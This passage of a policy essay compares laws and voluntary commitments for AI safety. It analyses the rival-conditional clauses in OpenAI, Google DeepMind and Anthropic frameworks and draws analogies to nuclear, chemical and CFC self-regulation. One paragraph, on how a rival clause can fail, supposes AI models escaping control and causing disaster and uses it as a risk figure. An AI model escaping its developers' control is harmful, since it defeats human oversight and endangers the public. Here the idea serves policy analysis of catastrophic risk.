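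A law can do more than a voluntary commitment because it can punish a breach and cover companies that never volunteered. Askell and colleagues mention that Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition because it expected the technology's safeguards to cost companies more than they would earn back. OpenAI also argued in September for international standards covering both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

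A law works especially well when companies must follow it to sell their products. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union. No maker could undercut the others there by still using lead, so they didn't have to trust each other to switch. An American law could likewise cover any AI model sold in the United States, including Chinese models.

A law restricting sales would work better for audits than for a delay between models, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it to anyone. A bill that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting in September has the same gap. It would let the commerce secretary require safety tests before a model is released, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), but companies would be most tempted to break a delay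 before release. A sales law also can't stop people from downloading an open model that a foreign company publishes for free.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that doesn't want to wait for a law can promise to be careful as long as its rivals are. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written a similar promise into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous.

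| Framework | When the rival clause applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards for that danger, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may decide not to adopt its own |
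| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay its most capable models if it can't meet a set standard |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most specific about when the company can lower its safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but these conditions make it stricter than OpenAI's one-line summary, "we may adjust our requirements", suggests.

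Google DeepMind's wording gives it more freedom. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society if only one company adopts them. It also wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever anyone else did. In February 2026, Anthropic divided the policy into measures it would take regardless of its rivals and recommendations for the industry that it couldn't promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that some of the recommendations had previously been unilateral commitments. Anthropic still commits unilaterally to filtering requests for help with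 biological and chemical weapons and to protecting its models from theft.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress by automating research.

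If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same kind of argument. In that case it has to match or exceed their protection against risk. If a competitor merely invents a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

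That leaves out a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the main danger in the race models. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay in that situation. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and in the July version it says it would strongly consider doing so, but rivals can't rely on these statements as they could on a duty to pause.

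People still disagree about how much the February change mattered. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence written in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that the old text communicated an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was therefore a massive change.

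The critic has the better argument about what outsiders could expect. The defender is right that the old promise was never as binding as it looked, since Anthropic could always rewrite its policy. But Anthropic would have had to break a clear promise in public, which is embarrassing. Now it can go ahead in a close race without breaking a promise.

### How a rival clause can help or fail

An unconditional promise to be careful has a weakness too, because it gives rivals no reason to be careful in return. In the original two-developer race, a developer gained by speeding up while its rival was careful, but both did worse once both were fast. If the rival has promised to be careful only while both are, it will speed up as soon as it notices that the developer has done so. A developer that expects this does better by staying careful. This conditional promise works as a threat only if the rival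 notices in time and the developer believes that the rival will respond.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses differ most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, a situation OpenAI complained about in its November memo. OpenAI's framework requires it to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has no duty to match its competitors, and so no duty to delay, until it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Anthropic's unconditional protections still apply, but they are less demanding than what it recommends for everyone.

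A promise that depends on every rival is also fragile. Suppose five careful companies each promise to stay careful unless another seems careless. If each has a 10 percent chance per year of misjudging any given rival, independently of the others, its promise has only about a 66 percent chance of lasting one year and a 28 percent chance of lasting three. Once one company relaxes its safeguards by mistake, the others have a reason to follow that isn't based on a misjudgment. Reports from embedded evaluators could reduce these mistakes.

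Companies could use such a clause as an excuse to weaken their safeguards even when they judge their rivals correctly. Suppose two developers' safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless third developer's rate 3. Under OpenAI's requirement to be more protective than the careless developer, the first two could drop to 4. If the careless one then fell to 1, they could drop to 2. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

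The argument for relaxing safeguards is reasonable for misuse but bad for loss of control. If terrorists can already use a careless company's model to make a pathogen, OpenAI's refusal to help them with an equally capable model prevents less harm. But one company's uncontrollable model doesn't make another's any safer. Suppose three companies' models each have a 2 percent yearly chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, for a total risk of about 6 percent. If one company relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 5 percent, the total rises to about 9 percent. OpenAI applies its clause to AI self-improvement as well as to weapons and cyberattacks, so it could use a misuse argument to excuse a loss-of-control risk. Limiting the clause to misuse would be better.

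The companies did more in autumn 2026 than their conditional promises required. OpenAI paused training in September, and Anthropic delayed a training run although it appeared to have no large lead. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Both decisions were voluntary, so either company could decide differently next time.

The frameworks can also fall behind the technology. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, at which a model creates a new way to cause severe harm. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might already have reached that level for cyberattacks. A rival deciding whether to trust the framework would have relied on a text that OpenAI considered out of date.

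A law would set a minimum standard for these promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union. It also keeps internal practices that go further. It could relax those in response to a careless rival, but not the ones the law requires.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the other American nuclear operators feared that one more accident could close all their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes the private regulator they set up, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies, grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face his peers.

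Embarrassment wasn't always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top managers soon left. Plants had fewer emergency shutdowns over the decade, and Rees gives INPO much of the credit. But the regulator also became stricter after the accident, so nobody can say exactly how much of the drop INPO caused.

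Like nuclear operators, AI developers fear a disaster at another company, and the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could copy the inspections run by INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety organization. But AI developers compete more directly. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions, so a company lost no customers by teaching another to run a safer plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one would learn valuable secrets at the other. Independent inspectors could solve that problem. The planned body also has no regulator behind it that could shut down a company's models, and only a government could make that threat.

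### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and openness. Members had to accept the programme, but in its early years it required no outside certification and set no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

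Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members. One likely reason is that a polluter could share the programme's good reputation without paying to clean up. The trade association that ran the programme later required members to get outside certification.

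The programme may have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. An accident hurts the company as well as its neighbours, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. This suggests that voluntary AI commitments will do more to prevent failures that embarrass developers than harms that fall on other people.

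Responsible Care closely resembles the White House Accord, which also has broad principles and no penalties. But the Accord requires an outside auditor from the start, so it may work better than King and Lenox's result suggests. Researchers could check whether Responsible Care's promises worked because regulators collected figures on each chemical plant's emissions. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how close each AI developer's models came to causing a disaster.

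### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, resisted restrictions for more than a decade. It accepted international limits in 1986, and the next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. DuPont still opposed ending production completely until March 1988, when new evidence linked CFCs to ozone loss and the company promised to stop making them.

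Self-interest helped bring about the international ban on CFCs. DuPont had been working on substitutes that it could sell for more, but customers had little reason to switch while CFCs were cheap. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in a ban. If they are right, DuPont gained from a rule that also protected everyone else.

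DuPont had two advantages that the leading AI developers lack. CFCs were about 2 percent of its sales, while almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from AI. DuPont also had a replacement product to sell, whereas a developer that slows down has no safer superintelligence to offer instead. The comparison fits restrictions on open weights better, because closed developers could sell their own models as the substitute, which is why open developers suspect their motives.

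The Montreal Protocol also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members agreed not to buy CFCs from countries that refused to join, and they later created a fund to help poorer countries pay to phase out CFCs. Governments could similarly allow the sale of advanced chips only to AI developers that accept a common commitment. This would give Chinese developers a reason to join only if the United States offered them chips that it now withholds.
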